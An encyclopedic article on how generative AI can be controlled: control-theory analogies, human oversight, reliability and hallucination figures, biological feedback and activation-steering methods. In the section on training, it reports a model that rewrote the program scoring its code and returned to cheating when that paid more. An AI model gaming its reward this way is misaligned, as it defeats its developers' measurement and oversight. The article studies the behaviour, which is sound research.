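# Controllability of generative AI and the reliability gained from human oversight

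## What control, feedback and oversight mean here

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material in response to a request. Its controllability is the degree to which the model itself, extra software around it or a human can keep that material close to what a person wanted. The vocabulary comes from engineers, who built control systems long before language models existed. People who write about AI have borrowed it, often loosely, and this causes some of the disagreement about whether anyone can control these systems.

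### A thermostat and a timer

A household thermostat is the usual example of a control system. Someone sets a target temperature, such as 20 °C. A sensor (the thermometer) measures the room's temperature, a controller compares it with the target, and an actuator (the boiler switch) acts on the difference, called the error. The state is the condition of the system at a given moment, in this case mainly the room's temperature. If the room cools to 18 °C, the error is two degrees and the boiler turns on. When the room is back at 20 °C, the boiler turns off. Engineers call this a closed loop, or feedback control, because the system repeatedly measures the result, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference.

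A timer that runs the same boiler from six to eight every morning is an open loop, because nothing measures the room's temperature. The boiler runs for two hours even if the room overheats on a mild day or stays cold because somebody left a window open. The thermostat's action depends on *r* − *y*, where *r* is the target temperature and *y* is the measured temperature, while the timer's depends only on the clock.

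Open loops are cheap to build and work well enough where conditions seldom change. Closed loops can fail too. If the thermometer is just above a radiator, it gives a high reading and the rest of the room stays cold. If the boiler is too small for a January night, the room never reaches its target temperature, even with a good thermometer. And if the target is set to 30 °C, a loop that works perfectly will make the room too hot. All of these faults have counterparts in AI.

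### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes an exchange in which a user asks for a flight to Boston on Tuesday. The model's reply contains an offer to book the flight and a question about whether the user wants morning or afternoon. The model builds this single reply by repeating the same step many times.

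The software first splits the text so far into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines information from different positions in the text and outputs new numbers, called the layer's activations. At the "noon" of "afternoon", for example, nearly all the weight falls on the "after" before it. For a text of *T* tokens with *d* numbers each, one layer's activations form a table of *T* rows and *d* columns. The model uses the last layer's activations to compute a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software selects one, such as the "ing" that completes "Morning". The software adds that token to the text and runs the whole stack again on the longer input. The model produces each token after the earlier ones are fixed and before any later ones exist.

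Text generation is a loop in the sense that output returns as input. If *s*ₖ is the text after *k* steps, then *s*ₖ₊₁ is *s*ₖ with one more token, which the model computed from *s*ₖ. Feedback control also needs a target and a measurement, and adding a token supplies neither. A boiler timer that runs one minute longer each day similarly uses each day's running time to set the next, without measuring the temperature. If the model writes "Wednesday" where the user wrote "Tuesday", it computes every later token from text that contains the wrong day, and no separate step in the loop compares the day with the request.

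Something like that comparison might still happen inside the layers. The user's request stays in the input, and training may have produced layers that use it. Only experiments can show whether this happens, because it cannot be determined from the architecture alone.

Training is a form of feedback because it compares the model's output with what the trainers want and adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that determine what each layer computes. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a model as nested processes along four axes, from the single token to the whole conversation, with training as the slowest loop. They object to relying on training alone because no training procedure can list every user, task and setting in advance. Correction during use can also come from outside the model. A program that runs the model's code and returns the error message acts as a sensor in the loop. A user who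 types "no, Tuesday" has measured the result, compared it with the target and acted on the difference.

### Three questions about control

*Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (2026) compares communities that have formed around AI agents, systems in which a model uses other software to carry out a task over several steps. The phrase "human control" appeared across these communities but had no shared meaning. In communities that put agents to work, it meant limiting what an agent could do, while in the more social ones it concerned legitimacy, identity and accountability.

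For weighing experiments, a different division is more useful. The word "control" runs together three questions, and the flight booking separates them:

- Can the model regulate itself, which here means detecting the wrong day and repairing it with no help?
- Can someone outside bring the model to a chosen output, say a reply that names Tuesday and runs to fewer than fifty words, by rewording the request or by adding machinery that acts on the activations?
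- Can a person who sees the wrong booking stop it before the airline takes the money, or undo it afterwards?

An answer to one of these does not carry over to the others. A car cannot correct its own course, yet it is easy to steer. A model that people could bring to any output at all would still produce errors if nobody knew which output was right: a lawyer who does not know that a case is fictitious has no reason to steer away from it. And a customer can often cancel a booking that came from a system nobody knows how to steer. (Control theory gives "controllable" a stricter, formal definition, which belongs to the question of reaching a chosen output.)

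### In, on and over the loop

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. People monitor the system and intervene when their judgement, a set criterion or the law calls for it. Oversight works if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Monitoring and intervening correspond to the thermostat's sensor and actuator. The feedback loop is incomplete if an overseer can see a fault but has no authority to act on it, or has a stop button but cannot tell when to press it.

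A person can oversee a system in three ways. A person *in* the loop approves each output before it takes effect. A person *on* the loop watches the system run and can intervene. A person *over* the loop sets goals and limits and reviews the overall results. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, separate the "in" from the "on" by what happens when the person does nothing. The person is in the loop, as a gate, if no output can result, and on the loop, as a switch, if the output goes ahead anyway. The two can look almost alike, as they do at neighboring levels of an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, so a distracted operator brings the process to a halt. At level 6, the computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, so a distracted operator lets an unreviewed action through.

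Baum and Laux treat oversight "over the loop", which is not their term, as two further forms of being on the loop: review after the event, through daily logs or weekly audits, and limits that someone sets beforehand and revises in light of results. Neither lets a person alter a particular decision as it happens. In one of their examples, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop), chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it (on the loop), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react (over the loop). A person can only adjust the braking's sensitivity in advance.

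"Human in the loop" has no settled meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it broadly to people who give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. A narrower sense, limited to people who can stop an output, is better for judging protection, because someone who labels training examples cannot stop a bad output later. Even in the narrow sense, having a human in the loop guarantees little. Baum and Laux count a compulsory signature as a gate even when the person signs routinely, but effective oversight also requires the capacity, information and authority to refuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recommends first limiting where AI may take part in decisions, then assigning a human reviewer to the uses that remain.

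### What "reliable" can mean

Two AI agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in consistency. Suppose that each attempts ten tasks five times and succeeds in 80% of its attempts. Agent A solves the same eight tasks every time and fails the other two every time, while agent B solves every task four times out of five. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency of outcome as the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.36. A reviewer can learn which two tasks to check in A's work, but any of B's tasks might fail.

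Neither figure reflects how bad the failures are. Rabanser and colleagues measure that separately, using the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the breach. They leave this measure out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. The overall score covers consistency, robustness to faults and rewording, and how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Over that period, accuracy rose a good deal and the reliability score rose only a little, although the newest models broke far fewer rules. The most recent models tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results may not hold for the strongest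 models of late 2026.

Doctors worry most about the severity of errors. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 cases from questions that physicians had sent to specialists (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025, since revised with tests from May and June 2026). Specialists rated the possible actions in each case for benefit and harm. Simply following the AI's advice would have created the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than four-fifths of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test, which are hard for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. Every model also did worse when the researchers altered details that should not have affected the advice.

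Oversight can improve one of these properties without improving another. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, and one of those errors would cause a disaster. A reviewer who corrects 40 of the other errors but misses that one raises accuracy from 95% to 99% without preventing the disaster.

### An error rate from the law

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight successive free default versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases. It counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed or if the case name did not match the reference. GPT-5.1, the latest version tested, hallucinated 6.57% of its citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of 2024. At GPT-5.1's rate, a brief with fifteen citations contains about one hallucinated citation on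 average. The true error rate is higher, because the count leaves out real cases cited for something they do not support. The often-quoted range of 17% to 33% for legal research tools describes products from 2024.

These were free models, and GPT-5.1 is no longer recent. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026, though again mostly cheap ones, at low reasoning settings. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the cited case stood for. In 1,670 questions, Demir had removed the right answer, so "none of these" was correct. Six generative models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions.

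Demir also tested a safeguard, which worked in the opposite way to the reviewer in the invented example. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of the six models, cited a wrong holding on 18.4% of a mixed set of questions, some with the right answer present and some without. Demir then accepted its answer only when a second, much cheaper model gave the same one. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, while the share of correct results barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.0%. Someone looking only at accuracy would have missed this improvement. However, 12.7% of questions went to a human reviewer even though the right holding was on offer, up from 3.0%. Demir also cites a public tracker that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year.

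### Four views

Some writers hold that generative models lack the control found in living things, which sense their own condition and act to maintain it. Amo Alonso and Pavone think engineers can build feedback control into the models by measuring what a model is doing and correcting it as it runs. Gaube and colleagues think human review can restore reliability where technical safeguards fall short, if organisations design the reviewer's job carefully. Mitchell and colleagues expect review to give less protection than it appears to, because long use of AI weakens the attention and skill a reviewer needs.

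## The view that generative models lack the control found in living things

Some neuroscientists, biologists and AI researchers think that generative models lack a kind of control that every animal has. Throughout their lives, animals act, sense the results and correct themselves. These researchers base the comparison on particular mechanisms in the brain and body.

### Forecasting the result of a movement

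When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the arm muscles. The eyes, skin and joints then send back signals about the hand's position, but in a fast movement the hand has already moved by the time they arrive. Wolpert, Ghahramani and Jordan point out that these delays make feedback control infeasible for rapid movements.

Their answer is a forward model, a process in the brain that predicts the result of a command before the senses report it. The brain combines a copy of the command with the arm's last known position to predict where the hand will be and what it will feel, and it can use that prediction immediately to steer the movement. When the real sensation arrives, the brain compares it with the prediction and uses any difference to correct the movement and improve later predictions. This is also the usual explanation of why people cannot tickle themselves. The brain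 predicts the touch and weakens its response to it.

In *An internal model for sensorimotor integration* (1995), the same three researchers had people move one hand in the dark while outside forces acted on it, then estimate where the hand was. They analysed how errors in these estimates changed over time, using the mathematics of combining a prediction with noisy measurements, and concluded that the brain runs an internal model of this kind.

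*Accurate Reaching after Active But Not Passive Movements of the Hand* (Coslett, Buxbaum and Schwoebel, 2008) reports on JD, a patient who had lost much of her sense of where her limbs were. After moving her own hand to a landmark, JD could reach accurately from there to a target without seeing her hand. When someone else moved her hand to the landmark, her reaching was severely impaired. Her brain had a command to copy only when she made the movement herself. JD is one patient, but the difference is hard to explain without a forward model.

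### Noticing conflict and error

In the Stroop test, people see colour words and name the ink colour. If the word RED appears in green ink, the habit of reading competes with the instruction and people answer more slowly. According to one theory, the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of the frontal lobes, detects this conflict, and the prefrontal cortex then tightens control by strengthening attention to the ink.

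Kerns, Cohen and colleagues tested the theory on 23 people in a brain scanner, showing them a new word every three seconds (*Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, 2004). If conflict leads to tighter control, people should handle a conflicting word better when it follows another conflicting word. They responded 56 milliseconds faster on average when it did. Critics had attributed earlier results like this to repeated stimuli, so the researchers excluded every trial that repeated the previous colour or word.

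The scans also matched the theory. The more active the cingulate was on one conflicting word, the more active the prefrontal cortex was on the next trial, and the faster people answered if the next word also conflicted. In the thermostat's terms, the cingulate is the sensor and the prefrontal cortex is the controller. The evidence is correlational, and Kerns and colleagues accept that some other region could drive both. They also say that nobody had yet explained how detecting conflict in the cingulate recruits control in the prefrontal cortex.

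People also monitor themselves for outright mistakes. Gehring, Goss and colleagues (1993), in *A Neural System for Error Detection and Compensation*, recorded the brain's electrical activity and found a signal that accompanies errors. The signal was stronger when people aimed for accuracy than when they put speed first, and it was related to their attempts to compensate for the error. *Cognitive Control*, a review from 2024, adds that people become slower and more accurate just after a mistake, even when nobody tells them about it. Some corrections come so fast that the brain must have begun them before the wrong response was complete. The equivalent in a language model is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model corrects its own answer without any external sign that it is wrong. Whether models can do this is an empirical question.

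### Seeing, and staying warm

Signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas, from ones that respond to edges to ones that respond to whole objects. Connections also run the other way. In the theory of predictive coding, later areas use them to send predictions of the input to earlier areas, which pass on only the errors in those predictions. A few rounds of this might settle whether a dark shape in a hedge is a cat or a plastic bag. If not, the viewer leans in or tilts their head. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, count such movements as part of seeing.

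A standard language model has no connections from later layers back to earlier ones. A later layer cannot revise what an earlier layer has computed, and can affect what that layer computes next only through the token that the model adds to the text.

The regulation of body temperature is the closest biological match to the thermostat. Neurons throughout a mammal's body respond to heat and cold, and their signals reach the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that, roughly speaking, compares them with a set value. If the body is slightly too cold, blood vessels in the skin narrow to conserve heat. If it is much too cold, the muscles shiver. The animal can also walk into the sun, or look for shelter before the night gets cold. Unlike a household thermostat, which regulates temperature for someone else's comfort, an animal dies if its own temperature drifts too far.

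### What passive learning leaves out

*Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2024) starts from active inference, a theory that describes all these loops in the same way. The brain constantly predicts its sensory input and works to reduce the difference between the prediction and the actual input. It can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A man who expects to be warm but feels cold may decide that the weather has changed, or he may put on a coat.

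On this account, a brain is a generative model, like a language model, but the two learn differently. An animal's model has to capture and control how the animal's own actions affect its senses, so each action tests the model. Generative AI learns passively from data, without such tests. Pezzulo and colleagues argue that intervening in the world is essential to developing genuine understanding.

Rafiee and Sutton illustrate the point with a traffic light. A system that has watched enough video can predict the order of the colours, but this doesn't help when the light fails and somebody has to stop the traffic or find the fault. The criticism is fair to a model that has seen only working lights, but less fair to a language model, because written text contains many accounts of people's interventions, including what drivers do at a broken light and how engineers repair one. A language model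 learns from tests that others carried out, though it cannot repeat them.

The argument is about understanding, so it needs an extra step to reach a conclusion about reliability. A system that never checks its predictions against results has no ready way to find out which are wrong. This claim is about feedback and doesn't depend on how we define understanding.

Pezzulo has since widened the comparison from brains to living matter in general. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, adopt a definition that they credit to the psychologist William James: intelligence means reaching a fixed goal by variable means. Their examples have little to do with thinking:

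- Flatworms in water that contains barium, which blocks channels their cells depend on, quickly lose their heads. They then grow new heads that work in barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes.
- In a newt's kidney, eight to ten cells normally form the wall of each tubule. If experimenters make the cells abnormally large, fewer cells form the same tube, and at the extreme a single cell bends round on itself.
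- Tadpoles with an eye transplanted to the tail can learn from what it sees, although the eye connects to the spinal cord and not to the brain.

From such cases Pezzulo and Levin draw five design principles for machines. One is control at every scale: cells, organs and whole animals each correct deviations from their own targets. Another is continuous rebuilding, so that an organism keeps its abilities while its parts change. In a language model, by contrast, the weights normally stay fixed during use, and no part of the model has a target of its own to restore. (Levin's laboratory has research funding from a company that wants to work in bio-inspired AI.)

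Rafiee and Sutton draw on a different tradition, the enactive one, which holds that an organism perceives through skilled contact with its surroundings. Sutton is also a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward and comes to favour the actions that scored well. They ask whether a system judges its own behaviour as it acts, and whether the standards it uses are its own. They think a language model fails both tests because it imitates human text and cannot evaluate its output without an outside signal. A control system measures its distance from a target moment by moment, and a reinforcement learning system goes further by judging a whole course of action by its results. But people still supply the target and the reward, while an organism's standards come from its need to maintain itself.

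The paper acknowledges that it has not turned these ideas into anything testable. It leaves open whether self-maintenance in a machine would mean maintaining its battery, its hardware or its learned skills, and whether a software agent with tools counts as having a body.

### Training on correct text only

Engineers make a similar complaint, based on how language models are trained. A language model gets most of its training from next-token prediction, and developers normally use a method called teacher forcing. Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Your flight leaves on Tuesday at noon". The software shows the model "Your flight leaves on" and compares its prediction with the real next word. If the model predicted "Wednesday", the software adjusts the weights to make "Tuesday" more likely. For the next prediction, the software shows "Your flight leaves on Tuesday" even if the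 model predicted "Wednesday", so during this training the model never has to continue a sentence that contains its own mistake.

The training error is the sum over all steps *k* of ℓ(*F*(*s*\*ₖ), *x*\*ₖ₊₁), where *s*\*ₖ is the correct text so far, *x*\*ₖ₊₁ is the correct next token, *F* is the model and ℓ measures how bad its prediction was. The formula doesn't include the model's own text, which the model has to build on in use. This mismatch between training and use is called exposure bias. The concern is that a small early error leads to text unlike anything in training, where further errors are more likely. Researchers have to measure how far this happens in practice.

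Amo Alonso and Pavone describe teacher forcing as an extreme form of feedback, because it cancels the entire error at every step. A driving instructor who grabbed the wheel at the slightest drift would keep the car in its lane, but the pupil would never learn to correct a drift. Control engineers face the same problem in open-loop identification, where they fit a model to data from a system that ran without feedback. The model can predict those data well and still be arbitrarily poor under the conditions that arise when it is used in a feedback loop. Amo Alonso and Pavone regard exposure bias as the same result in a new setting.

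Developers accept the drawback because teacher forcing is stable and fast. The correct text is available from the start, so the software can train on every position at once. Training on the model's own text throughout instead gives very noisy results early on, when the predictions are close to random. Scheduled sampling is a compromise that moves gradually from correct text to the model's own. The same drawback affects agents that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reaches, and those answers are added to the training data.

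This criticism is weaker for today's models for two reasons. First, the training text includes people correcting their own slips ("sorry, I meant Tuesday"), so models are trained on examples of recovery, though not from their own errors. Second, after the teacher-forced stages, many models go through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a complete answer on its own and the answer is scored. An answer that takes a wrong turn and recovers can score well, so this stage can train a model to recover from its own errors. The training signal is imprecise, however, because a single score covers the whole answer, and the tokens in the wrong turn get the same credit as the ones that repaired it.

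The score can also be wrong. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe an experiment in which a model learning to write code could rewrite the program that scored it. The model tried this from the start and failed, then began solving the problems properly. It went back to cheating later, when that raised its score more than further improvement did.

### Do tool-using agents close the loop?

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, responded to Pezzulo and colleagues' argument before it appeared in the journal. They accept active inference but use it to reach a different conclusion. They say a language model does act, because its words have effects. People carry out plans that a chatbot wrote, other software takes its output as input, and its text ends up on web pages. They call each token a "micro-action". In 2023, the model mostly lacked perception of the results. Developers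 trained a new base model about once a year, and little of what the previous one had caused made it back into training, so the loop from action to perception was open or at best very slow.

Kulveit and colleagues predicted that the feedback loop between a model's actions and its perception of their effects would tighten in three ways, listed here from slowest to fastest. A model's published output could enter its successor's training data, developers could use conversations with users to adjust later versions, or a model could learn continuously as it worked. They expected commercial pressure to push developers in this direction.

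The paper also describes a gap related to the forward model. A person's brain can tell the touch of their own hand from a stranger's, but a language model's output returns to it as the same kind of input as everything else. The paper compares this to delusion of control, a psychiatric condition in which people experience their own actions as the work of an outside force. Chat software now labels each passage as the user's or the model's, which supplies part of the distinction but not the prediction that a forward model makes.

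Tool-using agents have since gained much of the missing feedback between action and result. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again, often within seconds. If developers have also trained it by reinforcement learning on such tasks, its weights reflect the results of its own actions. "Passive" no longer describes such a system accurately. However, it still learns in separate episodes. The agent can use an error message while the message remains in its input, but its weights do not change until somebody trains the model again.

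Judged by their design alone, agents match the biological mechanisms unevenly:

| In living things | What a tool-using agent has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of an action's result, compared with the outcome | Sight of the outcome; it can also write down what it expects | A fixed part that makes the comparison every time |
| Detection of conflict or error, then tighter control | Error messages and failed tests | An assured signal when nothing outside reports a fault |
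| Return connections in vision | Its own text, which re-enters at the first layer | A path from later layers back to earlier ones within a pass |
| Regulation of the body | Targets and limits that people set | A condition of its own that it has to maintain |

Training could have produced substitutes for some of the missing parts inside the layers, and a list of components would not reveal them.

### Mechanism or function

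The biologists' own examples suggest that function matters more than mechanism. A newt's tubule has an opening down the middle whether ten cells surround it or one cell bends around it. The hypothalamus and a thermostat both keep a temperature steady, though they have no parts in common. If that holds for AI, a model needs a way to measure the right quantity soon enough and a way to act on the measurement, but it doesn't need a cingulate cortex. Automated tests do the measuring for a coding agent, and a search of a case database could do it for a lawyer's citations.

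Tools help a model catch mistakes only when those mistakes produce feedback. No error message appears when a doctor fails to order a test, a kind of omission that Wu and colleagues often found, and the first sign may be a sicker patient months later. For such tasks, tools do not replace the human ability to sense a mistake before anyone points it out, and the biological argument still largely holds.

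Self-maintenance seems the least necessary item in the table. A traveller who wants a flight to Boston wants an agent that pursues that goal, and an agent that also had to protect its own condition would sometimes have reason to do something else. Kulveit and colleagues raise the related worry that, if the loop were fully closed, a model might learn to change the world to fit its predictions.

Having something at stake gives animals a measure of success that is hard to cheat for long. An animal that fooled its own sense of hunger would starve, whereas the model that rewrote its scoring program did better by the only standard it had. The body's signals can be cheated too, as addictive drugs show. An AI system has no hunger to expose cheating, so its developers have to put the measurement somewhere the model cannot alter it.

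## The view that feedback control can be built into generative models

Amo Alonso and Pavone want engineers to add the missing correction themselves, without retraining the model or needing a full account of how it works.

### The argument from aircraft and power grids

In the middle of the twentieth century, engineers built aircraft, power grids and chemical plants that were too complicated to describe exactly. According to Amo Alonso and Pavone, control theory made such systems dependable anyway, because a controller needs only a few important measurements and a way to act on them. For example, an autopilot can hold an aircraft's altitude by reading the altimeter and moving a surface on the tail, without computing the airflow over every part of the wing.

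Nobody can predict a language model's behaviour by reading its billions of weights either. If the argument also applies to language models, this is less of an obstacle to controlling them than it seems.

The analogy is weakest at the sensor. An altimeter measures air pressure, and physics ties air pressure to altitude. No instrument measures the rudeness or truthfulness of a sentence so directly, so engineers have to train a sensor on examples, and it has the same gaps as the examples. Aircraft engineers also had approximate equations for how moving the controls would change the flight path. Amo Alonso and Pavone concede that the classical tools were not made for systems with so many variables, and that most of the methods they describe are the simplest ones that work.

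### Four places for a controller

Amo Alonso and Pavone's four axes are loops inside one another, and each has a state and an input through which a controller could act:

| Axis | One step | State | Possible control input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | One position in the text | The list of numbers for each token | How much of each earlier token carries forward, mostly a design choice |
| Depth | One layer | The layer's activations | A change added to the activations |
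| Generation | One more token, or one revision of a draft | The text produced so far | An adjustment to the rule that selects what comes next |
| Interaction | One exchange with a user or the outside world | The conversation so far | A prompt, an example or a correction |

The axes differ in what a controller can see and how early it can act. Along the depth axis, it can read the activations and change them before the model has produced a single word. Along the interaction axis, it sees only finished output and can respond only with more input, whose effect it cannot predict. The user who types "no, Tuesday" is a controller of this kind, and by then the whole reply exists. Amo Alonso and Pavone consider this the hardest axis to govern and think intervention there should be the last line of defence. (How far such prompting can move a model is a question for experiments on reachable outputs.)

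Ordinary token-by-token output is an open loop over the course of generation. Amo Alonso and Pavone reproduce a result from a system that repeatedly corrects a whole draft. By the end of generation, its average error was about a tenth that of token-by-token output. This error is a numerical distance, so a low value doesn't show that the finished text is true.

### The steering rule

The depth axis has the most fully worked-out method. It needs a sensor, an allowed band and a way to act.

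To build the sensor, engineers run thousands of labelled texts through the model, record one layer's activations for each, and fit a weighted sum that predicts the label. The sensor's reading is *ζ* = *W*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations, *W* the fitted weights, and *b* a fitted constant. The user then sets the range, *ζ*min to *ζ*max, in which the reading must stay.

While the model runs, the controller takes a reading at each chosen layer. If the reading is inside the band, it does nothing. If the reading is too high, it adds this change to the activations:

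*u* = (*ζ*max − *ζ*) *W* / ‖*W*‖²

Here ‖*W*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. If the reading is too low, *ζ*min replaces *ζ*max. This correction is the smallest change that brings the reading back to the edge of the band.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, 0.1 and 0.15, and the sensor's weights were 3 and 4, with *b* = 0. The reading is 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.9. If the upper limit is 0.5, the reading has to fall by 0.4. The squared weights add to 25, so the change is −0.4/25 times (3, 4), which is (−0.048, −0.064). The new activations are 0.052 and 0.086, and the new reading is 0.5. Lowering only the second activation would also work, but it would have to fall by 0.1, which is more than the 0.08 total length of the rule's change.

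The smallest change is meant to disturb the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. Many older steering methods instead add the same fixed vector every time, even when the reply was already acceptable. The rule takes a shortcut by finding the smallest change at each layer separately, because finding the best set of changes across all layers would take too much computation for every token.

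### Tests on text and on a robot

*LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) derived the rule and tested it on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, three open models with two to eight billion parameters. The goals were to reduce negative sentiment, reduce toxic language and switch the output from English to Spanish. In the sentiment test, each model continued 500 ten-word openings, half of which had led the unmodified model to write something negative. The rule reduced negativity about as well as the best rival steering method, and better than prompting or a fixed vector. The text stayed about as natural as before, measured by how predictable it was to another language model.

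The same automatic classifier labelled the sensor's training texts for sentiment and toxicity and then scored the results, so any blind spot in the classifier would affect both the labels and the scores.

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into a robot's movements. The table gives the share of trials in which the robot did what the researchers wanted. The wine-bottle test used 100 simulated trials, and the others used 50 trials per method on a real robot arm.

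| Wanted behaviour | No intervention | Prompting | Earlier steering method | The rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a wine bottle by its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug of coffee by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The rule added about 1% to the computing time. The gains are large, but the robot still put a finger in the coffee with a quarter of the mugs. Even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. In the last two tests, the robot only had to handle the right object, and nobody checked whether it could finish the task.

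Another test in the same paper limited how high the robot lifted an object. The rule worked well there, but so did clipping the robot's commands before they reached the motors. A height limit is easy to enforce from outside because height is easy to measure. The rule is more useful for choices like grip, which simple clipping can't set.

### What the guarantee covers

The arithmetic guarantees that the sensor's reading ends up in the band, but guarantees nothing about the behaviour that the reading stands for. A rule that computes the smallest change to the activations could in principle shift the reading without changing the text, much as someone could make a thermometer read 20 °C by warming the thermometer instead of the room.

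Cheng and Amo Alonso call a method "control" only if it guarantees a result and call everything else "steering". By that standard, their rule controls the activations but only steers the text. The guarantee would extend to the text only if the sensor were exactly right for every activation the model could produce, which they say is rarely the case.

In their tests, the sensor readings always fell within the chosen band, and lower bands consistently gave less negative or toxic text. But even the most extreme settings did not remove all of it. Only the switch of language covered the full range, from almost no Spanish to almost all Spanish.

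The sensors were trained on sentences from news, travel guides and books, but the researchers also tried to switch the models to Spanish on poems, parliamentary debates and computer code. Llama's average probability of producing Spanish, as scored by a classifier, was 0.99 on familiar text and 0.89 on code. Gemma's fell from 0.91 on familiar text to 0.61 on the debates and 0.29 on code. Gemma often wrote French or Portuguese instead. The sensor had learned only to tell English from Spanish, so it may not have been able to detect that Portuguese was also wrong.

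The rule also worked less well once the text had gone wrong. For example, text that opened in English could take several tokens to switch to Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso recommend the method more for preventing faults than for repairing them.

Buurmeijer and colleagues likewise say that their guarantee concerns the sensor's output and that the method does not guarantee safety. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a review, concludes that control with enforceable limits and verifiable guarantees has largely not been achieved.

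### Better controllers

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that common steering methods behave like a proportional controller, whose correction is a fixed multiple of the current error. Such controllers tend to stop short of the target.

A heater whose output is proportional to the temperature error settles short of its target. Suppose it is 10 °C outside, the target is 20 °C, and each degree of error produces enough heat to keep the room 4 degrees warmer than outside. The room settles at 18 °C, where the 2-degree error produces exactly the heat needed to stay there. It can't stay at 20 °C because the heater produces no heat when there is no error. A stronger heater that gave 9 degrees of warming per degree of error would settle at 19 °C, but stronger corrections are also more likely to overshoot.

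The standard remedy is a PID controller, which has three terms. The proportional term responds to the present error. The integral term adds up past errors, so the correction keeps growing while any error remains. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces overshoot. Nguyen and colleagues applied all three across a model's layers, treating each layer as a time step.

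They tested the method on 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. The share of toxic output fell from 4.2% to 0.5% on Gemma2-2B and from 5.8% to 0.7% on Llama3-8B. Scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama. Those toxicity figures come from one classifier. When a language model judged toxicity instead, Gemma's rate fell from 13.4% to 2.9%. Both measures show a large improvement, but the remaining toxicity is almost six times higher by the second.

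Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that Nguyen and colleagues' method is effectively open-loop. It computes the corrections in advance from example prompts, so the controller never measures the reply the model is currently producing.

Skifstad and colleagues also criticise Cheng and Amo Alonso's rule because it reacts to the current activations at each layer without predicting what the change will do in later layers, and so may change more than it needs to. Their own controller makes that prediction. They found that small changes within a layer have similar effects across inputs, so a linear approximation can stand in for the layer. They use these approximations to calculate in advance how strongly to correct at each layer, weighing the remaining error against the size of the intervention.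 The size of the actual correction then depends on a live measurement, as in a closed loop. They report better results than earlier methods on toxicity, truthfulness and several other tasks, and they derive a limit on how far the measured feature can end up from its target. The limit applies to a direction in the activations, so whether it constrains what the model does depends on the same link between reading and behaviour.

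### How reliable steering is

Even a perfect controller would need a feature that can be measured as a weighted sum of the model's activations. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) examined a common steering method, which takes the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of examples and adds it to the model's activations. The method worked only for behaviours that the model represents as a clear direction in its activations. Vectors computed from 5 to 30 examples varied widely.

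A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), built vectors from the same data but with different prompt formats. The similarity between their directions ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Vectors that pointed in different directions tended to succeed on the same datasets, but they sometimes had opposite effects on individual questions. An engineer who tested only the average effect would miss these differences, which can change the answer a user gets to a single question.

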